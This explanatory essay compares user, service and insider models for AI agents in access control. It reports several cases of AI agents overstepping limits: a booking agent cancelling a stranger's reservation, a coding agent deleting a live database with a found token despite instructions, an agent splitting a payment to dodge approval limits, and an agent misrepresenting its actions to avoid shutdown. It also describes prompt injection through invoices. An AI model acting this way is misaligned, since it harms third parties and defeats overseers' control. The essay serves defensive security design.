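# Should AI agents be modeled as users, services or insiders in access control?

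## What access control decides and what an AI agent asks of it

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may read, change or use what. For example, an accounts clerk may be able to open the invoice folder but not the payroll, and a nightly backup program may be able to copy every file but not delete any. Engineers built these systems for people who log in and programs that follow fixed instructions. An AI agent, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal, fits neither description well. An organisation that wants an agent to read its records and act on them still has to register it in the access system under some category.

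There is no agreement yet on what that something should be. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) sought public comment on the matter for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last or change with each task. Most of the terms available for answering these questions are fifty years old.

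### How a system decides on a request

When a clerk opens an invoice, the system goes through four steps. The first is identification, in which the clerk enters a name or number that belongs to nobody else. NIST adds in its digital identity glossary that an organisation must never give the same identifier to a second party in the same setting. The second step is authentication, in which the clerk proves the claimed identity by showing control of something the organisation has tied to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. The third is authorisation, in which the system compares the request with its rules and grants or refuses it. Finally, the system logs who asked for what and with what result. A good enough log also stops people from falsely denying what they did, which security engineers call non-repudiation.

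Each step can fail while the others work. A thief who uses the clerk's password passes authentication, authorisation then correctly applies the clerk's permissions, and the log records the clerk's name. If the rules let the clerk see too much, all four steps can work correctly and still expose data the clerk should not see.

Access rules and logs refer to principals. A principal is anyone or anything, human or software, that an access system can recognise and grant permissions to. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system" and did not assume that it was one person. Someone who looks after valuable data might use one principal for that work and another, without access to the data, for everything else, so that a slip in ordinary work does not harm the data. A database that may change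 only when a committee agrees could have a principal that no member can use alone. An account is the system's record of a principal's identifier, permissions and accepted proofs of identity. A permission allows one particular form of access, so permission to read a supplier's record does not include permission to change it.

A credential is what a principal presents to prove its identity or its right to act, such as a password, key or token. NIST uses the word more narrowly, for the record that binds an identity to such a proof. One kind of credential, the bearer token, works for anyone who holds it, including a thief, because the holder does not have to prove possession of a secret key. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out its use within OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to their data without giving it their password. The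 token's safety depends partly on the limits its issuer sets. These are a scope, which restricts what the holder may do, and usually a short life, which is 3,600 seconds in the paper's example.

A system can keep a list beside each object of the principals who may use it, or it can issue unforgeable tickets and admit whoever presents the right one. Bearer tokens are an example of the ticket approach, which is an old one. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that the choice affects accountability, because a system that checks a list has to know who is asking, while one that checks a ticket doesn't need to know that or establish how the holder got the ticket. Most real systems combine the two, as when an employee logs in against a list and receives a temporary ticket. If that employee passes the ticket to an agent, the receiving service can't tell from possession alone which of them is calling.

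Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper matter most for agents. Least privilege means that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or attack and shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the permission. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

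The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a recent version of that mistake. In its hypothetical case, an agent that handles customer support tickets relies on approvals it stored at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses and, through the stored approvals, reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request. Complete mediation would have blocked this access. Least privilege would have limited which functions the attacker could reach, but only if somebody had known beforehand what the agent's task required.

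### What an AI agent does

Administrators can usually work out which files ordinary software will open, because programmers fix its sequence of operations in the code. An agent has no such fixed sequence. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of conventional software and AI models, with one or more language models that plan and act, a memory of earlier steps and background knowledge, and tools for interacting with its surroundings. Some tools only retrieve information, by searching or reading a file, while others change things, by sending an email, running a command or writing to a database.

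These parts work in a loop. The agent reads its goal and the material available to it. The model chooses a tool and writes a call to it, for example a request for one supplier's record. The software around the model carries out the call with whatever credentials the agent holds, and access control can intervene at this step. The result, whether a record or a refusal, goes back into the model's input. The model revises its plan and chooses again, until it judges the goal met or something stops it. Booth and colleagues draw the same cycle, in which the agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times within one task.

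When access control refuses a request, a script halts or reports an error unless a programmer foresaw the refusal. An agent may look for another way to reach its goal. This accounts for much of an agent's usefulness and much of the difficulty in controlling its access.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, attribute that difficulty to agents composing their sequence of operations as they run, from text that mixes instructions with observations. They also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke, which an administrator connects, from what the agent is authorised to do with them, since the two are easy to confuse when setting up an agent. For example, an agent with an email tool and access to a contract is not thereby authorised to email the contract to an outsider.

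### Prompt injection and misalignment

Instructions and observations reach the model as one body of text, so an outsider can try to pass off observations as instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Kim and colleagues call the injection direct when the attacker controls part of the input that the user gives the agent, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. An indirect attacker needs no account in the organisation and no contact with the agent, and can plant the text in a document as ordinary as an invoice. An agent that follows the injected text acts with genuine credentials. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that one party causes to misuse authority it received from another.

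Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developer or deployer did not intend, and it can happen without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that switches off security updates because they require a restart. They also list behaviour that sounds more like disloyalty, such as an AI system misrepresenting its actions to avoid shutdown. Both fit the definition, which does not require malice or even anything like a motive.

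In an everyday case that came to light in August 2026, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a full fitness class (Axios, *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, 2026). The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it discovered that customers could cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the episode as specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention, and noted that the agent could not reverse what it had done.

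This is one incident, and the booking system was partly at fault. If it had checked every cancellation against the identity of the person who held the place, the request would have failed, whatever led the agent to send it. The gym had in effect been relying on customers not to try cancelling other people's places. Many access systems probably rely on human restraint in the same way, and their owners have had little reason to notice.

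Whether an access system treats agents as users, services or insiders, it has to handle their autonomy, delegation and possible misalignment. Autonomy means that the agent chooses its own steps, often without a person approving each one, so the permissions it will need are hard to list in advance. Delegation means that it acts on behalf of another principal and may pass part of the work to other agents that it starts itself. Possible misalignment means that an agent with valid credentials may use a permission for something nobody wanted, even when no attacker is involved. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because the agent is the one it claims to be.

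### A payments agent and three test cases

Suppose a company uses an AI agent in its accounts department. The agent reads incoming invoices, edits supplier records (including bank details) and queues payments for the bank. It takes instructions from a clerk, who may approve payments of up to 5,000 euros, and a manager, who may approve up to 50,000.

The invented company's set-up is more modest than the scenarios that already worry security agencies, but its agent can still get into trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors imagine a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

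In Case A, a supplier has invoiced 3,200 euros for a purchase order of 2,900. The agent could look for an explanation in the warehouse system's stock records, where a delivery note may list extra items, or in the buyer's mailbox, where the buyer and supplier may have agreed a new price. These searches need different permissions, and the administrator who sets them does not know which discrepancies will arise or where the agent will look first. Zhou and Zhang raise the same difficulty with an assistant that can either prepare a report from approved records on the company's own machines or retrieve a broader set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, even if the task needs none of them.

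In case B, several parties steer the agent at once. The clerk tells it to pay a supplier's outstanding invoices, and the manager tells it to pay an 18,000-euro invoice from the same supplier that day. One of the invoices includes a request to update the company's records and send all future payments to a new bank account. The agent has permission to edit supplier records. The request may be honest, since suppliers change banks, but it may also be a prompt injection. The clerk, the manager and whoever wrote the request have all supplied text that can affect what the agent does next, and the access system has to connect the resulting payment to somebody's authority.

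Case C involves no outsider. The clerk tells the agent to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices by the end of the week. One invoice is for 12,000 euros, and the clerk's limit is 5,000. The agent splits it into three payments of 4,000 euros and queues them under the clerk's authority. Each payment passes the check, and the supplier receives exactly what the company owes, but the manager who should approve amounts above the limit never sees the invoice. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar gap in a task that permits the purchase of one item. The agent in charge delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. An auditor who caught a human clerk splitting an invoice would ask about intent, but it is less clear what the auditor should ask about the agent.

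### Five ways to enter the agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to manage AI agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, but they also warn that governance mechanisms for human actors do not always apply to agents.

The payments agent could be modeled in five ways. The user model gives it an account like an employee's, with a role, a manager and the permissions that go with the job. The service model gives it either a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, or a short-lived cryptographic identity for the running software, and an administrator sets its permissions in advance. In the delegation model, the clerk or the manager grants the agent an OAuth token, and the agent acts on that person's behalf within the token's scope. The insider model assumes that any party with authorised access can do harm, so it applies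 the monitoring and divided responsibilities that companies use to guard against their own staff. The separate-category model registers the agent as a new kind of principal, neither user nor service, with its own identity and a sponsor, a named person who answers for its existence, permissions and removal.

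## The case for treating an agent as a user

A company can treat its payments agent as a user in two ways. It can let the agent work in a clerk's account, using the clerk's password or a browser where the clerk has already logged in. Or it can give the agent a new account with a role in the accounts department, a manager and an end date, much as it would for a temporary employee. The access system treats the clerk and the agent as one principal when they share an account. A separate account makes the agent its own principal, though of a type designed for people. Arguments about whether agents are "users" often conflate these two arrangements, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

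### What a borrowed account offers

An agent that logs in with a clerk's account can start work immediately. It can use every system the clerk can, including the bank's website and suppliers' portals, which may not offer a separate login for software. The clerk's restrictions also apply to the agent, so if the clerk can't open the payroll folder, the agent can't either, and nobody has to write a new rule. Responsibility seems clear too, because the clerk started the agent. A clerk who runs a spreadsheet macro is responsible for the result, and a company could apply the same rule to an agent.

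NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the agency's identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, mostly warns against this practice but also explains its appeal. Developers prefer to work on their own machines, and an agent that runs in the developer's account can start writing software or building spreadsheets immediately. Consumers have fewer alternatives than companies do. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for passwordless login, is exploring ways to give agents their own credentials tied to a person's, but that work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep handing over their passwords until the secure option is also easy.

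### What an employee-style account offers

Organisations already have a routine for managing human accounts. When the personnel department records a new employee, administrators create an account in the directory, the organisation's master list of principals. The employee's job determines which groups the account joins, and each group grants permissions. The employee's manager confirms or removes those permissions in periodic access reviews. A change of job should bring a change of groups, and an administrator disables the account on the employee's last working day. Companies often do this badly and old permissions pile up, but they have staff, software and auditors for it.

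Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an audience in January 2025 that companies would bring in agents "just like you onboard an employee". Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, quotes the remark to disagree with it. Dern wrote for Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing non-human accounts, and objects that agents have no designated owner, no standard process for limiting their permissions and no procedure for removing their access when they are retired. A company could supply all three by giving each agent a manager, an access review and a leaving date. The list is therefore a weak argument against employee-style accounts, and seems instead to describe what happens when nobody puts agents through any routine.

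Dern's hypothetical example is harder to answer. Developers give a cost-cutting agent permission to read cloud bills, then to shut down idle machines. They also mistakenly give it permission to change access rules. When the agent is denied access to something, it creates new identities with the permissions it lacks and never deletes them. An access review might catch the original mistake. But Dern supposes that such an agent could create dozens of privileged identities in a day, and a quarterly review could leave them in place for weeks.

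A second argument for the employee-style account is that much office work passes through systems that accept only people. For example, an invoice query arrives by email, a colleague answers it in a chat channel, and the calendar shows who is away. An agent with a mailbox and a name in the chat directory can join this work without anyone having to rebuild those systems, and colleagues can see that they are dealing with the agent.

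Companies also have strict controls for their most powerful human users, such as database administrators. Privileged access management keeps the passwords for sensitive systems in a central store, releases them for a limited time when someone needs them, and monitors their use. Prince (2026), in *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users*, recommends extending it to agents. Prince writes for Okta, which sells such controls, but the recommendation is still sensible, because an agent whose permission expires after an hour can't use it to do damage overnight. However, the headline describes agents as privileged users, while the Okta product manager whom Prince interviews calls them "privileged machine identities". The controls evidently work for both user and machine accounts, so their maturity is a reason to apply them to agents but only a modest reason to call an agent a user.

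### How Microsoft gives an agent a mailbox

Microsoft sells the most fully documented version of the employee-style account, which is a hybrid. Entra Agent ID is the part of Entra, Microsoft's directory and login service, that is for agents. Each agent gets an agent identity, which belongs to the same technical class as the entries Microsoft uses for applications. Microsoft's *Entra Agent Users* lists what an entry of that class cannot have, including a mailbox, personal file storage, membership of a chat channel and a place in the organisation chart.

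For agents that need access to systems that serve only users, Microsoft offers an optional second entry, the agent's user account. Each account belongs permanently to one agent identity, and each identity can have only one account. Suppose the payments agent needs to read its own mail. The agent identity first authenticates with its own credential and receives a token. It then uses that token to get a second one, issued for the user account and marked as belonging to a user. The mail system, which serves only users, accepts the second token. The account has no password or passkey, so nobody can log in to it in the ordinary way. Administrators cannot give it a privileged administrative role, and its usual permissions resemble those of a guest.

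The arrangements around an agent's account look much more like employment. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, which documents a preview product, describes agents that have their own mailboxes, appear in the organisation chart and can be mentioned by name in documents by colleagues. In a notice, Microsoft told customers that the chart would show agents under a sponsor's supervision and that the company would keep a deleted agent's resources for 30 days. Rencore's *Agent User*, a reference page from a company that sells tools for overseeing Microsoft systems, shows that each account's record links to real users as its manager and sponsors.

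The agent appears as a user to its colleagues and in the mail system, but its credentials come from the software side of the directory. Microsoft advises customers to create the user account only when an agent needs to act as a user or reach something reserved for users. The company has a commercial interest in the arrangement, since an agent with a mailbox needs a licence.

Existing systems accept these accounts immediately, so an agent can be given access unintentionally. Many companies fill groups automatically, with rules such as "every account whose type is member". *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test of one such rule on a newly created agent account. The account matched because "member" distinguishes staff from guests and doesn't indicate whether an account belongs to a person. An agent added to the group can inherit whatever the group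 provides, such as software licences, shared files or access to applications. Adding a condition that excludes accounts created from an agent template prevents this. A plausible variant of that condition, which compares the same property with an empty string, matches neither people nor agents and would empty the group without an error message.

Whoever wrote the original rule had no reason to mention agents. The payments agent could therefore start with permissions that nobody in the accounts department chose for it, and its manager would learn of them only by checking what each group grants.

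### What a human account assumes

The rules for human accounts rest on assumptions about people that administrators rarely write down. One is that a single person uses each account. An agent that borrows a person's account breaks this assumption. Giving the agent its own employee-style account formally preserves it, but several people may give that agent instructions, and it may work on many tasks at once. An investigator who knows which account was used therefore learns less than they would if the account belonged to a person.

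Another assumption is that the holder can pass a multi-factor login, which requires two different kinds of proof, typically a password and a code on a phone. In a borrowed account, the clerk supplies both and the agent takes over the open session, so the clerk's login at nine in the morning doesn't prove who queued a payment at noon. Microsoft exempts its agents' user accounts from multi-factor login because they can't hold the usual factors. These accounts have no password to steal, which reduces the risk, but their protection now depends on how well the company guards the credential of the underlying agent identity.

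Human accounts are also designed for users who act at human speed. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) describes an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that serves car rental firms, and the backups stored on the same volumes. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It found a token with enough permissions and deleted the data with a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, less time than a colleague would need to notice an alert and find the person responsible.

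Like the gym, many employers count on people not to use everything their permissions allow. A finance employee may have access to every contract on a shared drive but never open most of them. Davé (2025), in *What Kind of Identity Should Your AI Agent Have?*, argues that a scope that is acceptable for a person becomes dangerous for an agent, because the agent may use any part of it that helps to reach the goal. At PocketOS, the agent had written instructions not to do anything destructive without approval, but it took a destructive action without approval anyway. A human engineer who found an unfamiliar token might also have used it, but would more likely have asked what it was for.

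Davé and Auth0 both have a commercial interest in the question. Davé wrote for Aembit, which sells access management for software, and Auth0 sells an identity service for agents. Auth0 belongs to Okta, so the same corporate group has published arguments both that agents must be privileged users and that they aren't users. The PocketOS incident is imperfect evidence against user accounts specifically, because the agent used a token it found, not a login it had been given. A service account with the same permissions would have allowed the same command. The incident does undermine the habit of granting wide access and relying on the holder's restraint, which is more common with human accounts because it works more often there.

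Lastly, companies rely on sanctions to deter employees from misusing their accounts. An employee who misuses an account may be fired or prosecuted, which keeps many people from breaking rules that the software doesn't enforce. An agent has no salary or career to lose. A company can discipline the agent's sponsor, which may make the sponsor more careful about what the agent can access, but no comparable threat deters the agent itself as it decides what to do.

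Multi-factor login has the best technical substitute of these assumptions. A company can also partly replace human speed and judgement by limiting the agent's actions per hour and narrowing its permissions, but the agent's account then no longer works much like an employee's.

### Why shared credentials destroy accountability

Saltzer and Schroeder treated the principal as the unit of accountability, but when an agent shares a clerk's account, two parties act as one principal. NIST calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts. Besides the risk of a leaked password, sharing makes it hard to prove who did what. Suppose the log records that the clerk changed a supplier's bank details. If the clerk blames the agent, the company can't refute that from the log, and a dishonest clerk could make the change by hand and say the same. The company loses non-repudiation for everything the clerk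 does, including work in which the agent played no part. NIST says non-repudiation matters most for financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

If an agent shares a clerk's account, a company that wants to stop the agent has to disable the account or change the password, and either step also stops the clerk. Monitoring software that builds a profile of the clerk's normal activity will also include the agent's activity, which makes both a stolen password and a malfunctioning agent harder to spot.

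NIST raises a related objection to agents that run in a user's local account on a laptop. Every command such an agent runs carries the user's authority, so nobody needs to give it a password. The agent can therefore impersonate the user anywhere the account has access, and the organisation may face the consequences of actions that the user neither understood nor agreed to. Local agents also tend to leave long-lived keys in ordinary files, and they are hard to register centrally, so a security team may not know how many there are. As a partial remedy, NIST suggests running the agent in a sandbox, where it can execute code but reach little else. This limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't help an auditor tell whether the person or the agent gave a particular command.

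These objections rule out a borrowed account wherever a company needs to prove who did what. They are weaker against giving the agent its own account. NIST recommends that agents have unique identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. An employee-style account provides the identifier, but an entry in the organisation chart is not enough to tie the agent to its operator.

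### Whose account was it? The gym and Kiro

The gym-booking assistant that cancelled a stranger's place most likely used the login of the man it was working for, although the incident looks at first like a break-in. The notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which relays a press report, leaves open whose login it was. But the man had asked about his own place on the waiting list, and *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) identifies the assistant as OpenClaw, open-source software that people commonly run on their own computers and connect to their own accounts.

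If that is right, the argument that an agent borrowing a clerk's account can do no more than the clerk needs a qualification. The man's account did limit the agent, but it allowed far more than he had ever tried. ASD advises online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and to authenticate their users appropriately. Authentication wouldn't have made up for the missing ownership check, because a genuine member's session would have passed.

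At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, the account clearly belonged to an employee. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had contributed to a 13-hour disruption the previous December. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the disruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region.

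Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation is probably correct about the access failure. The agent acted with an engineer's permissions, and those permissions were too wide. The agent may still have mattered, because permissions can stay too wide for years without causing harm if the people who hold them never think of deleting a live environment to fix a fault. AWS later required a second person to review changes to live systems, which protects against hasty engineers as well as agents.

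### Whether a user's permission is enough

In both of those cases, the person had a right to use the account. Whether that person may let an agent use it when the system's owner objects is a separate question. Amazon has been testing it in court against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for a customer.

Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store. Much of the dispute was over Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string (a label on each request) that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, on the ground that the agent entered accounts with customers' permission but not Amazon's.

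That view had a precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 case in which Facebook had sued Power Ventures, whose service gathered a person's social media contacts in one place. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have voluntarily shared their credentials with that company.

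On 4 August 2026 the same court nevertheless lifted the order against Perplexity. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the customer "accesses" Amazon's computers with the agent's help. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and an agent is a tool, not a person in that sense. It also mattered that Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions, so only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

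The ruling is narrow. The judges found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so they never decided whether a customer's permission would have been enough if it had. Smith also confined the holding to the facts of the case and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. An agent that runs on its maker's servers and logs in from there with a customer's password might resemble Power Ventures more than Comet.

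Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). A footnote in the August opinion had still left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law, in which it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's personal assistant, under the conditions that Amazon's customers accept. It complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use what people share without seeing their passwords.

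So far, hacking law has been more permissive about borrowed accounts than the site owner's terms. The payments agent could have the same problem at the bank, whose contract may forbid it to log in even if the clerk allows it. This is simpler inside the company, because the employer owns the systems and can decide whether an employee's permission counts.

### The payments agent under each version

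Suppose the company's agent queues a payment of 4,000 euros to a supplier. The two versions would leave these traces:

| | Borrowed account | Employee-style account |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The clerk's, in a session the clerk opened | `ap-agent-01`, with the head of accounts as its manager |
| Permissions | Everything the clerk may do, with payments up to 5,000 euros | Read invoices, edit supplier records, queue payments up to a limit of its own |
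| Log line | `user=clerk action=queue_payment amount=4000 result=allowed` | `user=ap-agent-01 action=queue_payment amount=4000 result=allowed` |
| To stop the agent | Lock the clerk out or end the session | Disable `ap-agent-01` |

It is better to log an agent's actions under its own identity, as with an employee, than under a clerk's borrowed account. Microsoft's *Entrabot Identity Research* describes a working agent that records its actions under its own identifier in the directory. With such a log, an auditor can pull every payment the agent has queued and might notice that three payments of 4,000 euros each match a single invoice for 12,000. If the agent used the clerk's account, those payments would be mixed in with the clerk's own.

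The payment limit is more awkward, because the agent works for both the clerk and the manager. If the agent's own account has the clerk's limit, it can't pay the manager's 18,000-euro invoice. If it has the manager's limit, the clerk can have it pay the 12,000-euro invoice in a single payment. The log will name the agent but not the person who asked, unless the agent uses tokens that name both. With borrowed accounts, the agent would use the clerk's login for small payments and the manager's for large ones. If it keeps both sessions open, it can queue a payment as the clerk and approve it as the manager, and the log will attribute the two steps to two different people.

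## The case for treating an agent as a service

The payments agent could instead log in under its own name with no person present, as the company's nightly backup program does. Most large organisations already run many programs like this, and an agent is also a program. But the service model covers very different arrangements, ranging from a password-like string in a settings file, which its critics usually have in mind, to a certificate that expires within the hour, which its defenders usually have in mind.

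### How a program logs in

An administrator who sets up a service account works out which permissions the program needs and, ideally, grants only those. Nobody expects a backup program, for example, to need more permissions later, because its programmers decided what it would do before it ran. The account has no set end date, so it can easily outlive the project that needed it.

The simplest credential for such a program is an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software, and the key is a long random string that the program sends with each request. A key normally works until someone replaces it. Lane (2026) writes in *Key And Token Rotation Needs An API In An Agentic Age* that people have usually done this by hand, logging into a dashboard, clicking "regenerate" and copying the new value. People put off chores like this,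 so a key may stay valid for years.

The OAuth client-credentials grant lets a program use a long-lived credential to get a temporary access token. OAuth usually involves a person who agrees to share their data, but no person takes part in this grant. The program sends the organisation's authorisation server its identifier, the scope it wants and proof of its identity, such as a secret or a statement signed with a private key. The server checks the proof and issues a token in the program's own name, often valid for an hour or less. The program presents the token to the API and requests another when it expires.

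The program still needs an initial credential to prove its identity. If that credential is a secret stored in a file, anyone who copies the file can request new tokens for as long as the secret works.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify running software

Workload identity removes the stored secret. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming pieces of running software and proving those names to other software. SPIRE is an open-source system that puts the standard into practice. A SPIFFE name looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://company/finance/payments-agent`. The payments agent would get its identity as follows:

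1. An administrator registers the name with a central SPIRE server, along with the conditions a program must meet to receive it. One condition might be that the program runs from a particular container image, which is a packaged copy of a program and its supporting files.
2. A SPIRE helper on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. It uses evidence from a source the server already trusts, such as a signed statement from the cloud provider. (SPIRE's developers call this helper an agent, but it contains no language model.)
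3. The payments agent starts and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password or key.
4. The helper finds out from the operating system and the platform which process is asking, which image it came from and where it is running. It compares the answers with the registered conditions. This check is attestation, meaning the collection of evidence that software is what it claims to be and runs where it claims to run.
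5. If the conditions match, the server signs a short-lived identity document. This is usually a certificate tied to a private key that never leaves the machine, and by default it lasts about an hour.
6. The payments agent shows the certificate to the invoice system and proves that it holds the private key. The helper fetches a replacement well before the certificate expires, so nobody has to remember to rotate anything.

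A thief who copies the certificate can't use it without the private key. SPIFFE also allows bearer tokens as identity documents, and a thief can use a stolen token only until it expires.

The helper relies on the operating system's reports, which an attacker who controls the machine could falsify. For high-risk agents, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper with contributors from Google, Amazon, IBM and other companies, describes a stricter check. The agent runs in a sealed area of the processor, which generates the keys and signs a measurement of the loaded code. A separate service verifies that measurement before it issues the identity document. The coalition also suggests that a company can require a signed record of the model's identifier, version and provider, and block high-impact actions if the loaded model doesn't match. This protects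 against an attacker who replaces the approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. But a company that rents its model over the internet can attest only its own part of the agent, and has to trust the supplier about the rest.

None of this grants permissions. The administrator still has to write rules for each name, and the invoice system has to apply them. hoop.dev's *non human identity vs shared service accounts*, a vendor's guide, calls an identity "documentation, not a control" if nobody checks it at the point of connection.

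### Why an agent resembles a service

An agent starts from a file and runs on machines that the company or its cloud supplier controls. It can't pass a multi-factor login designed for people. Attestation is a more natural test because it examines the program itself. Even Microsoft's agent that has its own mailbox starts from a software credential.

Short-lived credentials also suit agents. Many agents exist only for the length of a task, but NIST observes that organisations don't always give them credentials that expire when the task ends. If an injected instruction made the payments agent email its API key to an outsider, the key would work until somebody noticed. A ten-minute token would probably expire before the outsider could do much with it. The coding agent at PocketOS destroyed the live database with a token it had found. If all of a company's tokens expire quickly, an agent will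 find fewer that still work. The whole company has to adopt the practice, however, as NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may look for orphaned credentials that give it more access.

Stopping an agent is easier than dismissing an employee. An operator can end the process, remove its registration and start a clean copy from the approved image within minutes, with no notice period or handover. Restarting also clears any injected text from the agent's working memory, though not from a long-term memory store. The Coalition for Secure AI wants software to manage the whole lifecycle, from issuing the first identity to revoking certificates, deleting secrets and marking the identity as retired.

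Most of the tools needed to treat an agent as a service already exist. NIST names SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 as standards that companies can use now to identify and authorise their agents, and describes newer proposals as additions to them. An organisation with a good access control system for its ordinary software could therefore add agents to it without building anything new.

### Verified code and unpredictable behaviour

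With an ordinary service account, a programmer knows from the code which files the program opens, and the administrator grants access to those files. Attestation then confirms that the running program is the one the programmer had in mind. An agent's code doesn't reveal which files it will open, because the model chooses its tool calls partly based on text that nobody had seen when the administrator set the permissions.

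For example, on Monday the payments agent reads an ordinary invoice and queues a payment. On Tuesday it reads the invoice with the request to send all future payments to a new bank account, and it edits the supplier's record. The container image, the model version and the name on the certificate are the same on both days. SPIRE would correctly renew the certificate on Tuesday afternoon, since nothing it checks has changed. The sealed processor wouldn't help either, because it measures the loaded code, and the invoice arrived afterwards as data. A second copy of the agent might read the same invoice and leave the record unchanged, since language models usually generate text partly at random.

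A defender of the service model could reply that the behavior of much ordinary software also depends on its input. A verified web browser runs code from whatever page its user opens, and a verified database deletes a table when it receives the right command. But browser makers confine a page's code to a sandbox, and a programmer who lets a customer type database commands into a name field has made a fixable mistake. The payments agent has to read invoices and decide what to do about them, so if an invoice misleads it, no single line of code is at fault.

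Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) argues that code sets the security boundary for a service account but can't do so in the same way for an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language. It also reports a test that gives some support to each side. An Okta employee built an agent with read-only access to investigate a server in the company's lab. The model reliably refused to open the file that stores the server's password records. After a few attempts, it agreed to read a map of a running program's memory, which a real investigator might want to see, but the server's rules on permitted commands blocked the request.

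This is one vendor's demonstration of its own product, but there is little reason to doubt that the mechanism works. Permissions that an administrator sets outside the model still hold when the model makes a bad decision, and treating an agent as a service is a good way to set such permissions. They worked in the demonstration because the administrator had already decided that the agent's job didn't require the memory map. But the payments agent's job includes editing supplier records, and a rule that lets it make legitimate changes to bank details will also let it make fraudulent ones.

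### What a shared service account hides

A service account's log, like an employee-style account's, omits the person who made the request. This seldom matters for a backup program, since nobody requests each night's backup, but it matters a good deal for an agent that takes instructions from several people. Okta compares a record that an agent accessed a server with a record that Jason's agent did so, in a session Jason started at 6:51 p.m. after a multi-factor login. Even an attested certificate wouldn't put Jason in the agent's log, because it identifies only the software.

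When several agents share an account, the log doesn't show which of them acted. Suppose the payments agent, an agent that chases late-paying customers and an old reporting script all use an account called `finance-svc`. If a supplier's bank details change, an auditor can't tell which of the three changed them. The company also can't cut off one without replacing the key for all three. And the account must have every permission that any of them needs, so the reporting script can pay suppliers.

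Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team with a tight deadline giving a procurement agent an existing service account that has broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceeded the agent's delegated authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while trying to fix data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. Investigators have to reconstruct events from chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which is sufficient alone.

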